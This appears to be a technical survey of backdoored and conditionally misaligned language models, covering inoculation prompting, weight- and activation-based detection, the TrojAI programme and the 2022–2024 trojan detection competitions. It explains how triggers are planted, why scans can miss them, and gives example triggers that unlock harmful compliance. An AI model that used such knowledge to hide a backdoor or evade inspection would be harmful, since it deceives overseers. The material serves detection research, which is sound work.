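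All of these models trained on answers that other models or people had written. Anthropic, however, uses inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers, often with its reasoning included. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on deliberately wrong trivia answers and tested them with the inoculation prompt present. GPT-4.1 gave 21.6% misaligned answers after training on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 2.1%, while Qwen3-32B's barely changed. Including reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek's rate to 3.1%. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear how much conditional misalignment inoculation leaves in a production model.

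Tests of inoculation may also overstate its benefit. Concurrent work that the paper cites argues that a model may look better simply because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model can learn to show the bad behaviour only when that sentence is present, whatever the sentence says. In several of that work's experimental set-ups, fixed prompts unrelated to the bad behaviour also weakened it. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that there was no fixed sentence to learn, often brought much of the behaviour back.

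In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice. When trained without inoculation, the model gave misaligned answers 54.0% of the time. When trained with inoculation, it gave them 53.4% of the time if the inoculation prompt was present and 11.3% if it was absent, so the misalignment now depended largely on the prompt but was about as frequent as before when the prompt was present. When the training data used sixteen versions of the prompt, the rate without it rose to 24.2%. In a related set-up with 30,000 harmless examples added, even a meaningless tag worked as a trigger. The models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

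### When harmless data creates the trigger

In most of these experiments, the bad examples would have caused misalignment on their own, and the harmless ones only limited where it appeared. Clarke and colleagues found that harmless examples can also help cause it.

Their bad examples were answers that gamed a stated scoring rule. For instance, when the user said they would score a definition by its proportion of technical terms, the answer was just a list of technical terms. All the bad examples had an inoculation prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The harmless examples were the untrained Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Each training set had 970 examples.

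A model trained only on the bad examples gave 6.7% misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When the team replaced 776 of the bad examples with harmless ones, leaving a fifth as many, and trained for the same number of steps, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, it was 4.5%. These figures come from the most misaligned of five checkpoints, but that can't explain the difference, since a model trained only on harmless examples and selected in the same way reached 5.4%.

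The harmless data had to resemble the bad data. The rate was 9.7% when the team used general instructions instead, and 6.0% when it used maths problems, no higher than with bad examples alone.

The effect was much larger in an experiment with a harmless trait. A copy of Qwen3-8B, told to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. Training another copy on these lists never made it answer in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists had no effect, so the extra training steps were not the cause.

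Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every bad example contains both the task and the trigger, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the trait. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, which is the stronger feature. Clean examples of the same task rule that out, leaving the trigger. The share of the trait that the model then shows on triggered chat prompts is

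L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 bad examples but no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples shrinks the last term to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. Adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

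This fits the general pattern of the German result, but not every other result. A Gemma model learned the same trigger from 50,000 lists without any clean data. Saxena's models also tied bad medical advice to a trigger when every training example was harmful. Clean data is not always necessary for a model to learn a trigger, but a developer can no longer assume that a batch of data is safe just because training on it alone had no effect.

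### Activations and weights when the trigger is absent

Clarke and colleagues also examined the activations of two of the German models, which gives some of the most direct evidence so far on what a scan of ordinary prompts would find. They obtained a "German direction" by telling the original model to answer in German and measuring how its activations changed. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the original's at the last token of several hundred chat prompts. At the layer they report, the instruction to answer in German produced a shift of length 736.

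When the prompt mentioned Michael, the backdoored model's activations moved 600 along the German direction. With other names they moved 207 in total, but almost at right angles to that direction, so only about 29 along it. The other model, trained only on lists written for Michael, never answered in German, yet its activations moved 51 along the direction with those other names. An inspector ranking the two by activation projection on ordinary prompts would have found the model without a working backdoor more suspicious. This compares only one model of each kind, and answering in German is not misalignment, but it shows that a backdoor can slightly affect activations on ordinary prompts and still be undetectable by this method.

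The backdoor was also hard to find in the weights. The team trained three more models, each with five names as triggers for five languages, and examined how fine-tuning had changed an MLP output matrix. The top five singular vectors of this change matched the language directions no better than random vectors did, even at the layer where the match was closest.

In the worked example of the silent unit, the backdoor wrote along the direction of interest, so the left singular vector revealed it. A real backdoor might instead make a small change that activates mechanisms the base model already has. As evidence, Dubiński and colleagues cite Lasnier and colleagues (2026), who found that the attention heads active in language-switching backdoors overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. If misalignment works the same way, comparing singular vectors with a misalignment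 direction could miss it. However, the test covered only one kind of matrix, and the signal may be elsewhere.

### Which assumptions of backdoor detection survive

Detectors built for planted backdoors often rely on the trigger being a fixed string. Here the trigger was anything to do with the sea, a request for Python formatting, or a sentence of a certain form. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* suggests why exact words may not matter. The researchers measured the average change that fine-tuning had made to a model's activations on its training prompts, then added this change to the base model's activations on unrelated questions. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than when they added a random vector. A prompt may therefore trigger misalignment if it puts the model in roughly the same state as the training prompts did. This gives trigger inversion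 many more inputs to find, but still no fixed output to optimize for.

As with planted triggers, even the right cue often fails to produce a misaligned answer. For a 95% chance of seeing one, a tester who has the cue needs about 12 answers from the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code, 33 on the fishing-trip question, and 730 from the model later trained on 10,000 harmless chats. A single misaligned answer might not prove much, since 4.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers on Clarke and colleagues' test were misaligned even before fine-tuning. The tester would have to compare the model's rate with the base model's.

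The hardest assumption to replace is that every model is either clean or backdoored. The AUC and the false positive rate both depend on this division. But the GPT-4.1 models that misbehaved only in a classroom context would have counted as clean on the usual questions, so a detector that correctly flagged them would have been counted as giving false positives. Researchers could instead score detectors against a measured rate of misalignment, but they would only know the rate for the cues they had tried.

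An inspector with the base model can still compute the weight difference. The misalignment is also as broad as in the planted cases, so a direction taken from another misaligned model might still be relevant. An uploader who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to disguise it, although asking them about it won't help.

These developers may also be willing to describe their training data, so prompting is more promising than against an attacker. If a model's description mentions recipes or code, a tester can set the usual questions in a kitchen or pose them as a coding exercise. This would probably have exposed several of the models above within a few dozen answers. But Dubiński and colleagues think testers are unlikely to guess the cues without knowing which data was bad. That seems right for large developers, whose training data comes from many teams and outside suppliers in many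 formats. A tester would have to try every format, including ones the developers may not know are there, such as Qwen's default prompt.

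## The TrojAI programme and detection from weights

Testing a backdoor detector requires building many models with known backdoors and not telling the detector's developers which models have them. The largest effort of this kind is TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research groups competed to tell the two kinds apart. Several groups used only the weights. They did very well on small networks, but there is much less evidence for large language models.

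### How the tests worked

IARPA meant the programme for people who receive a finished model and know little about how it was made. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. IARPA wanted software that would find such a backdoor before anyone deployed the model.

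*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the test procedure. For each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built a new collection of models. They published some with labels, so that competitors could train detectors on them, and kept the rest on NIST's servers, where competitors could not examine them by hand. Competitors submitted their detectors as packaged programs. NIST ran these on the hidden models without an internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter.

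The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added text classifiers, question-answering models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware classifiers. Large language models did not appear until April 2024, and their three collections contained 194 models, or 1% of the total. The number of labelled models fell from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round. The organisers wanted detectors that could work with few examples.

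In the image rounds, a typical trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. Many triggers worked on only one kind of sign. To train a model to respond this way, the test team included images of other signs with the polygon and kept their correct labels. This makes the backdoor more specific, but it does not replace clean control models that were also trained on images with polygons.

The team trained models from random starting weights whenever it could afford to, because this made weight analysis harder. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with very different weights even if they do the same thing. If they start from the same published model, an inspector can study how their weights differ. The team fine-tuned models in all the language-model rounds because training from scratch was too expensive, so in this respect those rounds should have suited weight analysis.

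### An outlier in the final layer

The simplest weight test, from a group at the University of California, San Diego, uses a single matrix. An image classifier usually ends with a matrix that has one row per class. The score for class i is wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is the row for that class and h is the vector of features the network extracts from the image. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. In most image classifiers, h is the output of a ReLU, so it has no negative entries.

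Suppose a trigger has to make a classifier label every kind of sign as a speed limit. The speed-limit class must then score highest whatever other features the image has, and training can achieve this by increasing many of the weights in that class's row. An ordinary class needs large weights only on the few features that distinguish it. The weights in the speed-limit row therefore tend to have an unusually large sum.

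If the sums for five classes are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 5.2, Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

Q = (5.2 − 2.4) / (5.2 − 1.8) = 0.82.

The usual 95% cutoff for five values is 0.71, so the test flags the model and identifies the likely target class. If the largest sum were 2.6, Q would be 0.25 and the test would not flag the model.

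This test needs no images and, in principle, no other models. But row sums vary naturally between architectures, so Reese and colleagues suggest using known clean and backdoored networks to set the cutoff. The test is also designed for triggers that work on every class. A trigger that affects only stop signs requires a smaller change to the row.

Little of this carries over to a language model. Its final vector has both positive and negative entries, and its final matrix has a row for each token in the vocabulary. If the payload is broad misalignment, there is no single target token whose row should stand out.

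### Statistics of whole matrices

A group at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley computed many statistics for every layer, including the mean, the spread, the extreme values and the singular values. They trained an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to predict from these statistics whether a model had a backdoor. The classifier learns which statistics matter, so the researchers don't need to know in advance what a backdoor looks like.

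One of these statistics is the stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over its singular values:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁².

A matrix with five singular values of 3 has a stable rank of 45/9 = 5. If fine-tuning raises one of them to 6, the stable rank falls to 72/36 = 2. A backdoor that adds one strong direction might lower the stable rank this way, but so might any other strong change.

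In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that backdoored models might have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. On image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, the average size of the weight matrices identified backdoored models no better than guessing. A random forest given each matrix's size separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly, but nobody had a good explanation for why these features worked.

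ICSI's larger set of statistics did much better, with an AUC of 0.99 on small networks that detect malware in PDF files and 0.95 on question-answering models. Scoring all the models in the PDF round took only about ten minutes.

### Reordered units and learned features

Comparing weights across models is difficult because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. If two units swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same thing. An attacker could shuffle the units on purpose, but randomness in training already gives them different orders in different models. The same weight position can therefore play different roles in two models.

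Singular values do not change under such shuffling. A team at the research institute SRI International tried to learn other features with this property by building it into the detector. A general quadratic function of three inputs has 13 coefficients, for instance, but only four remain if the result must be the same in any order:

f(x) = a + b · Σxᵢ + c · Σxᵢ² + e · (Σxᵢ)².

Four are still enough for a thousand inputs. The SRI team stacked layers built on this principle so the detector could learn complicated functions of a weight matrix that don't depend on the order of its rows and columns.

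On the PDF malware networks, feeding in the raw weights gave an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 when the same team summarised the weights as histograms. ICSI's hand-picked statistics still did better on that round. The raw-weight method also needed too much memory for larger models. It could not handle ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from a language model is almost 17 times as large as each of those.

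### A linear classifier for weights

Huster and colleagues tried a simpler method. They treated each model's weights as the coordinates of a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and tested whether a flat surface could separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.

Their standard method first subtracts the reference model, the common model from which the others were fine-tuned, to get the weight difference ΔW. It then divides each matrix of differences by its standard deviation. Because of the subtraction, this division adjusts for how much fine-tuning changed the matrix rather than for the size of the original weights. Subtraction alone cannot make the points easier to separate with a flat surface, since it moves them all by the same amount.

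Next, the method discards most of the data. It trains a small classifier on each matrix or vector of parameters and keeps the 25 that best predict the labels of held-out models. Within those, it measures how well each individual weight separates clean from backdoored models and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction. Logistic regression turns these into a probability,

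p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x holds the 1,000 values and training chooses w and b.

For models trained from random weights, Huster and colleagues also flattened each matrix into a list and sorted the numbers, so that the order of the hidden units no longer mattered. They tested this on image models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition whose backdoors were designed to evade detection. The table compares AUCs with and without sorting, and includes three TrojAI architectures that started from pre-trained weights.

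| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, 10 object classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, 100 object classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
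| TrojAI, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The method worked on three of the four challenge tasks only after the weights were sorted. These results come from repeatedly holding out 10% of the 250 training models per task, the only models whose labels the organisers had released, so they are not official competition scores. Sorting appears to hurt when the models share a starting point, presumably because it discards each weight's position. But the sorted version scored 0.99 on the leaderboard for that same TrojAI round, so how much it hurts is uncertain.

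An inspector won't usually know what kind of trigger to expect, so a detector should also work on kinds it wasn't trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing classifiers with two different triggers. A detector trained on one trigger and tested on the other had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and did little better than guessing without it. This is encouraging, although the models in each comparison had the same architecture and task. The method generally needed about 50 labelled models to work well.

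### Scores by round

The next table gives AUCs from the TrojAI leaderboard and the final report. The average file size is each collection's total size divided by its number of models. The last column covers methods that run the model, mostly trigger inversion. A dash means the sources give no score for that type of method.

| Round | Average file | ICSI statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion and related |
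|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – | – |
| Game agents, July 2023 | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 8 MB | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Game agents, August 2023 | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 145 MB | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 149 MB | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
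| Question answering, August 2023 | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12,700 MB | – | – | 1.00 |

The linear classifier beat every competing method on the September 2022 image classifiers. Its results are impressive because Huster and colleagues used the same method across rounds, while most competitors adapted theirs to each round.

File size alone does not explain the scores, since both weight methods did well on the question-answering models, the largest models for which such methods have scores. These models had been fine-tuned from standard pre-trained models, so the linear classifier could subtract the pre-trained weights. Without that subtraction, its AUC on the round fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

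The worst failure came in February 2023, when the linear classifier did no better than guessing. The object detectors kept hidden for testing differed from the published ones in both their data and their triggers. Only one competitor exceeded 0.8, and it used trigger inversion. For a public hub, this failure matters more than the successes, because an inspector can't expect a stranger's backdoor to resemble the ones in a training set.

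### Why the signature fades in large models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the inspector has a set of reference models, and that it works significantly less well on large, complex models. They attribute the difference to spare capacity, since a small network has so few weights that a backdoor must change some of them a lot, while a large network can produce the same effect through many tiny changes.

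For example, suppose a backdoor has to raise an internal signal by 8, and can spread that increase evenly over n weights that each receive an input of 1 when the trigger is present. Each weight must change by 8/n, which is 0.5 for 16 weights and about 0.002 for 4,096. If weights ordinarily vary by about 0.02 between clean models, the first change is 25 times the usual variation and the second is a tenth of it. Someone who examined the weights one at a time would easily notice the first change and miss the second.

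In the larger case, the backdoor would still be detectable if the inspector knew which 4,096 weights to add up. The changes would total 8, while the ordinary variation, if independent across weights, would total only about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. General statistics such as the mean or the largest weight don't use this information, but a known misalignment direction might, because it specifies how to combine the weights.

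Experiments suggest that detection is harder in larger models, but they don't isolate the effect of size. ICSI found that detection was less accurate on larger models when the data set and trigger type were held fixed. However, larger models also give the detector more features, which makes overfitting easier, and the architectures differed. In an earlier round with several text tasks, the linear classifier did better on question-answering models built on the simpler DistilBERT and Electra than on those built on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues see this as support for the spare-capacity explanation.

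Another group on the programme tried to measure directly how much of its capacity a network uses. They trained tiny networks to separate coloured dots and recorded how many different patterns of active units each layer produced. They expected a backdoor to take up some of the unused patterns. On simple data, the measure often differed by 0.5 to 0.8 between clean and backdoored networks. But retraining a network from a new random start could shift it by nearly 0.5, and on a harder spiral pattern the backdoor made almost no difference. The measure also requires running the network, so it is not static analysis.

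A shortage of labelled models may matter as much as capacity. The April 2024 round provided 12, fine-tuned from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. If six of them had backdoors, there would be 924 ways to choose those six. A weight unrelated to the backdoor would have a 2 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, with either its six highest or its six lowest values in the backdoored models. Among 7 billion weights, about 15 million would do so by chance. A method that picks the 1,000 most predictive weights could easily pick only weights unrelated to the backdoor.

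With 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, the chance that a given weight separates the two groups perfectly by luck falls to 2 in 126 trillion, so even one such weight in the whole model is unlikely. The linear classifier might therefore work on language models if someone paid to fine-tune 50 of them. The final report's chapter on weight analysis contains no scores for the language-model rounds, so its pessimistic assessment of them is based on the trend in smaller models and on the capacity argument. Later detectors work on LoRA adapters, which make the experiment cheaper.

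### Language models and trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. It produced AUCs above 0.9 in most of the image and text rounds. Unlike weight analysis, it can work on a single suspect model without a large set of labelled ones. If it succeeds, it also gives the inspector a candidate trigger to test, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability.

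Inversion takes a lot of computing time. In the object-detection rounds, existing inversion tools would have needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising combinations of objects. The final report suggests screening models by their weights first and using inversion to check the suspicious ones. That makes sense for a large hub, but only if the screening misses few backdoors.

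The most successful method on language models, the same team's detector BAIT, looks for the payload rather than the trigger. If a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of the payload, appending it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Given the correct first token, the model tends to produce the rest of the sentence even without the trigger.

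BAIT had a perfect AUC on both versions of the April 2024 round. An SRI method that looked for unusually well memorised text also scored 1.00 in that round. The round had only 12 hidden models, but a perfect ranking would be unlikely by chance. In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five search methods that its developers adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

These backdoors were easier to find than the organisers had intended. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would complete the phrase. The test team then switched to a payload with no fixed wording. The model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to the question. The advertisements often had not appeared in training.

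In the October 2024 round of instruction-following models, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6. The new kind of payload is a likely reason, although the training data had also changed. Emergent misalignment varies even more than the advertisements did, so BAIT's perfect score is weak evidence that it could find a model that becomes malicious when triggered.

### Detectors that overfit

Since most weight detectors are trained models, they can learn quirks of the particular collection of models they were trained on. NIST checked for this in two ways, using detectors from the early image rounds.

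For the February 2021 round, it compared scores on the published models, the hidden test models and a further set it had held back. Many detectors did better on the published models, as one would expect from some overfitting, but about equally well on the other two sets. This suggests that competitors had not gradually tuned their detectors to the leaderboard, although they could submit repeatedly.

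NIST also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. The task was the same in all three rounds, but detectors that did well on their own round often did poorly on the others. One team's detectors became more general over time, and its February 2021 entries worked well on the models from August 2020 and moderately well on those from December. The comparison scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, so a detector could have ranked the models fairly well and still scored badly because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

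Reese and colleagues report that techniques for image models often failed on text models, even when the general idea carried over, and that teams had to redesign a lot for each new domain.

### Natural backdoors

Some of the false alarms came from clean models that behaved as if they had backdoors. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. Anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The final report calls such weaknesses natural trojans. They resemble the accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found in language models.

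Natural patterns that nobody had planted were a particular problem for trigger inversion in the August 2020 image round. An inversion tool might find a small pattern that turned one class into another, even in a clean model. The Purdue team developed a further check, Ex-Ray, which compares the pattern with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, for example, giving one of them the other's nose will change the classifier's answer. Ex-Ray identifies the internal units that distinguish the two classes in clean images. If the suspicious pattern acts mainly through those units, Ex-Ray classes it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and of another by 25%.

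The test team also tried to prevent false alarms by making its models more accurate and more resistant to deliberately misleading inputs. That is reasonable in a competition about planted backdoors, but not all models on a public hub will be so well trained. For someone deciding whether to use a model, it may not matter much whether an exploitable weakness was planted.

The origin of a shortcut strongly affects whether a weight detector can find it. If fine-tuning introduced the shortcut, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights contains it, but clean models trained on the same data may contain it too, making it look normal. If the base model already had the shortcut, subtracting the base weights removes it from what the inspector examines.

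## The public trojan detection competitions, 2022 to 2024

While IARPA's programme was running, academic researchers held three public competitions on the same problem. In 2022 entrants had to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones, and the best methods worked directly from the weights. In 2023 and 2024 entrants were given language models known to be backdoored and had to find the triggers. Nobody managed this in 2023, even though the best teams could make the model produce every payload. In 2024 the top two entrants came close with a very simple comparison of weights, but that comparison finds nothing in many ordinary fine-tunes.

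### 2022: image classifiers

The Trojan Detection Challenge took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and Huster and colleagues later tested their linear classifier on its networks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the main track, for which the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors designed to be hard to detect. The organisers used four standard data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs in 10 and in 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger was a small random patch or a pattern blended into the whole image, and it made the network choose one fixed class whatever the image showed. Entrants received a third of the networks with labels and were not allowed to train backdoored networks of their own.

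Two more tracks used only backdoored networks. Entrants predicted the target class in one, and the position and shape of the trigger patch in the other. The organisers scored each predicted patch by its overlap with the true one, which is the area the two patches share divided by the total area they cover. The table compares the winners with Neural Cleanse, which is a trigger-inversion tool and was the strongest baseline on all four tasks.

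| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect backdoored networks | AUC | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: detect evasive backdoors | AUC | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The networks in the last row came from a track in which entrants tried to build backdoors that the baseline detectors would miss. The result showed that new detectors can perfectly detect a backdoor even when known detectors do little better than guessing.

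A team called Exness won the main track, relying largely on static analysis. Like ICSI in TrojAI, it trained a simple model on summary statistics of each layer's weights. Another team, IUB, fed the weights to a classifier designed for time series and got a perfect score in the final round. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

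That seems too optimistic for language models. The networks were small, and entrants had 250 labelled ones for each data set, made in the same way as the hidden ones. The organisers credit the Exness statistics with strong results on the digits and photographs but not on the traffic signs, the only data set for which the networks were transformers.

Locating the patch was much harder than detecting the backdoor. The winner's overlap score of about 28% is what two patches of equal size get when each covers 44% of the other, so the winner's guesses were usually in roughly the right place but rarely matched the exact trigger. The next competition was entirely about recovering triggers.

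### 2023: recovering triggers from a language model

The 2023 challenge, again at NeurIPS, used two models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. One trigger was a sentence about investing one's income in the company Magic Leap, and its target was a Linux command.

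Entrants in the 2023 competition had far more help than an inspector normally would. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar recall in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that entrants had the weights of both the backdoored model and its base, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one.

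The final score was the average of two measures, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, set out in detail. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the prompt is one of the entrant's strings. It doesn't matter whether the string resembles the planted trigger. Recall measures that resemblance. For each planted trigger y, it takes the best match among the entrant's guesses x for that target, and then averages:

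recall = average over y of [ max over x of BLEU(x, y) ].

BLEU is a score for text overlap that researchers developed for machine translation. With equal weights it is

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼,

where pₙ is the share of the guess's n-word runs that also occur in the trigger, and BP is a penalty for guesses shorter than the trigger.

This measure is generous. Suppose a guess and a trigger are both 12 words long and share only one run of four words, such as "what is the best". Their BLEU score is (4/12 × 3/11 × 2/10 × 1/9)^¼, or about 0.21. Entrants could also submit 20 guesses for each target, and only the best match counted. Sentences sampled at random from text similar to the known triggers therefore had a recall of 0.14–0.17 without any analysis of the model.

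The methods in the next table all start from a string and repeatedly replace tokens to make the target output more likely. They use the model's gradients to decide which replacements to try. The results are for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
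| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team increased REASR from 0.07 to 0.99, but its recall was still no better than that of random sentences. Most other participants also had a REASR close to 1. No participant succeeded at recovering the triggers, so the ranking mostly reflected skill at forcing outputs.

### Why many strings produce the same output

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible triggers, which is part of the explanation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them made the model output a particular Linux command, about 10¹⁷ strings would still do so, including the ten planted triggers. Training can teach the model to behave normally on some strings close to a planted trigger, but it will never cover more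 than a tiny fraction of the other strings that produce the command.

However, an experiment by the winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, suggests that a better search would not have been enough. They started their search at known triggers to see whether it would stay there. In the final model it stayed at about a third of them, and in an earlier practice model at only 5.5%. For the others, a small change to the planted trigger made the target even more likely, so a search for the string that best produces the target will usually leave the planted trigger even if it starts there. The team tried several other objectives that might favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

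How much this matters depends on why the inspector wants the trigger. Any string that produces the payload will reveal it, but blocking the trigger in a deployed system requires the planted phrase, because a filter for a substitute string would let the real one through. A substitute is also weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor, because entrants in the competition's other track used the same kind of search to force chosen outputs from Llama 2 models that had none. To show that a string is more than an ordinary adversarial input, an inspector would at least have to compare the suspect model with its base, for example by measuring how long the search takes in each.

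*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) treats verification as a separate step after the search, because other strings can act like the real triggers. Their method changes the candidate or the prompt around it and uses the model's reactions to tell real triggers from the others. Khilar avoids having to make this distinction by claiming only to recover a "trigger-equivalent" token, since training on one phrase probably makes similar phrases work too.

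In the 2023 models, the winning team found a trigger for one target more easily when it started the search from a known trigger for an unrelated target. Sometimes the search then needed only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues discovered this late and could not explain it. One possibility is that all the planted triggers put the model into a similar internal state. If so, the 1,000 backdoors would share a mechanism, which should be easier to find in the weights than 1,000 separate mechanisms. The team tried to work out what the fine-tuning had changed inside the model but failed, and it blames extra training that the organisers had added to make the triggers harder to find.

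### 2024: comparing token embeddings

The third competition took place at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report* how they used human preferences between pairs of answers to train five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. In a quarter of the training examples, they planted a trigger and marked the harmful answer as preferred. Each model had its own trigger, such as "ILoveAppleJuice" or "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and complied with any harmful request if the user added its trigger.

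Entrants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of five models. The organisers appended each string to 2,300 test questions and scored the answers with a reward model, a separate network trained to judge safety. Low scores meant harmful answers. An entrant's result was the sum of the five models' average scores.

| Entry | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | – | −37.7 |
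| TML | Embedding comparison or gradients, with random search | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | Embedding comparison, then ordering the tokens | −29.7 |
| Cod | Genetic algorithm | −20.4 |
| No trigger | – | 12.0 |

Both leading entries used token embeddings. A language model's embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, here about 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. When a token occurs in a text, the model looks up its row and puts it into the residual stream. In training, a row's gradient comes only from texts that contain its token. The tokens in a strange phrase like "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" are rare in ordinary conversations but appeared in a quarter of one model's training examples, so their rows should have moved unusually far in that model.

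For a token t and two models r and s, the distance between the rows is

D(t) = ‖eₜ(r) − eₜ(s)‖.

If the token "Real" belongs to the fifth model's trigger, its row should differ between the fifth model and each of the other four. A token from the first model's trigger will also stand out in the comparison between the fifth model and the first, but not in the other three. Common words should mostly cancel out because all five models trained on the same conversations. TML therefore listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each comparison and kept those that appeared in all four lists.

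This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Narrowing the full vocabulary to 50 candidates reduces the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to about 3 × 10⁸. TML then searched by replacing one random token at a time and keeping the change if the answers became more harmful. Only the embedding comparison is static analysis, since the search has to run the model thousands of times.

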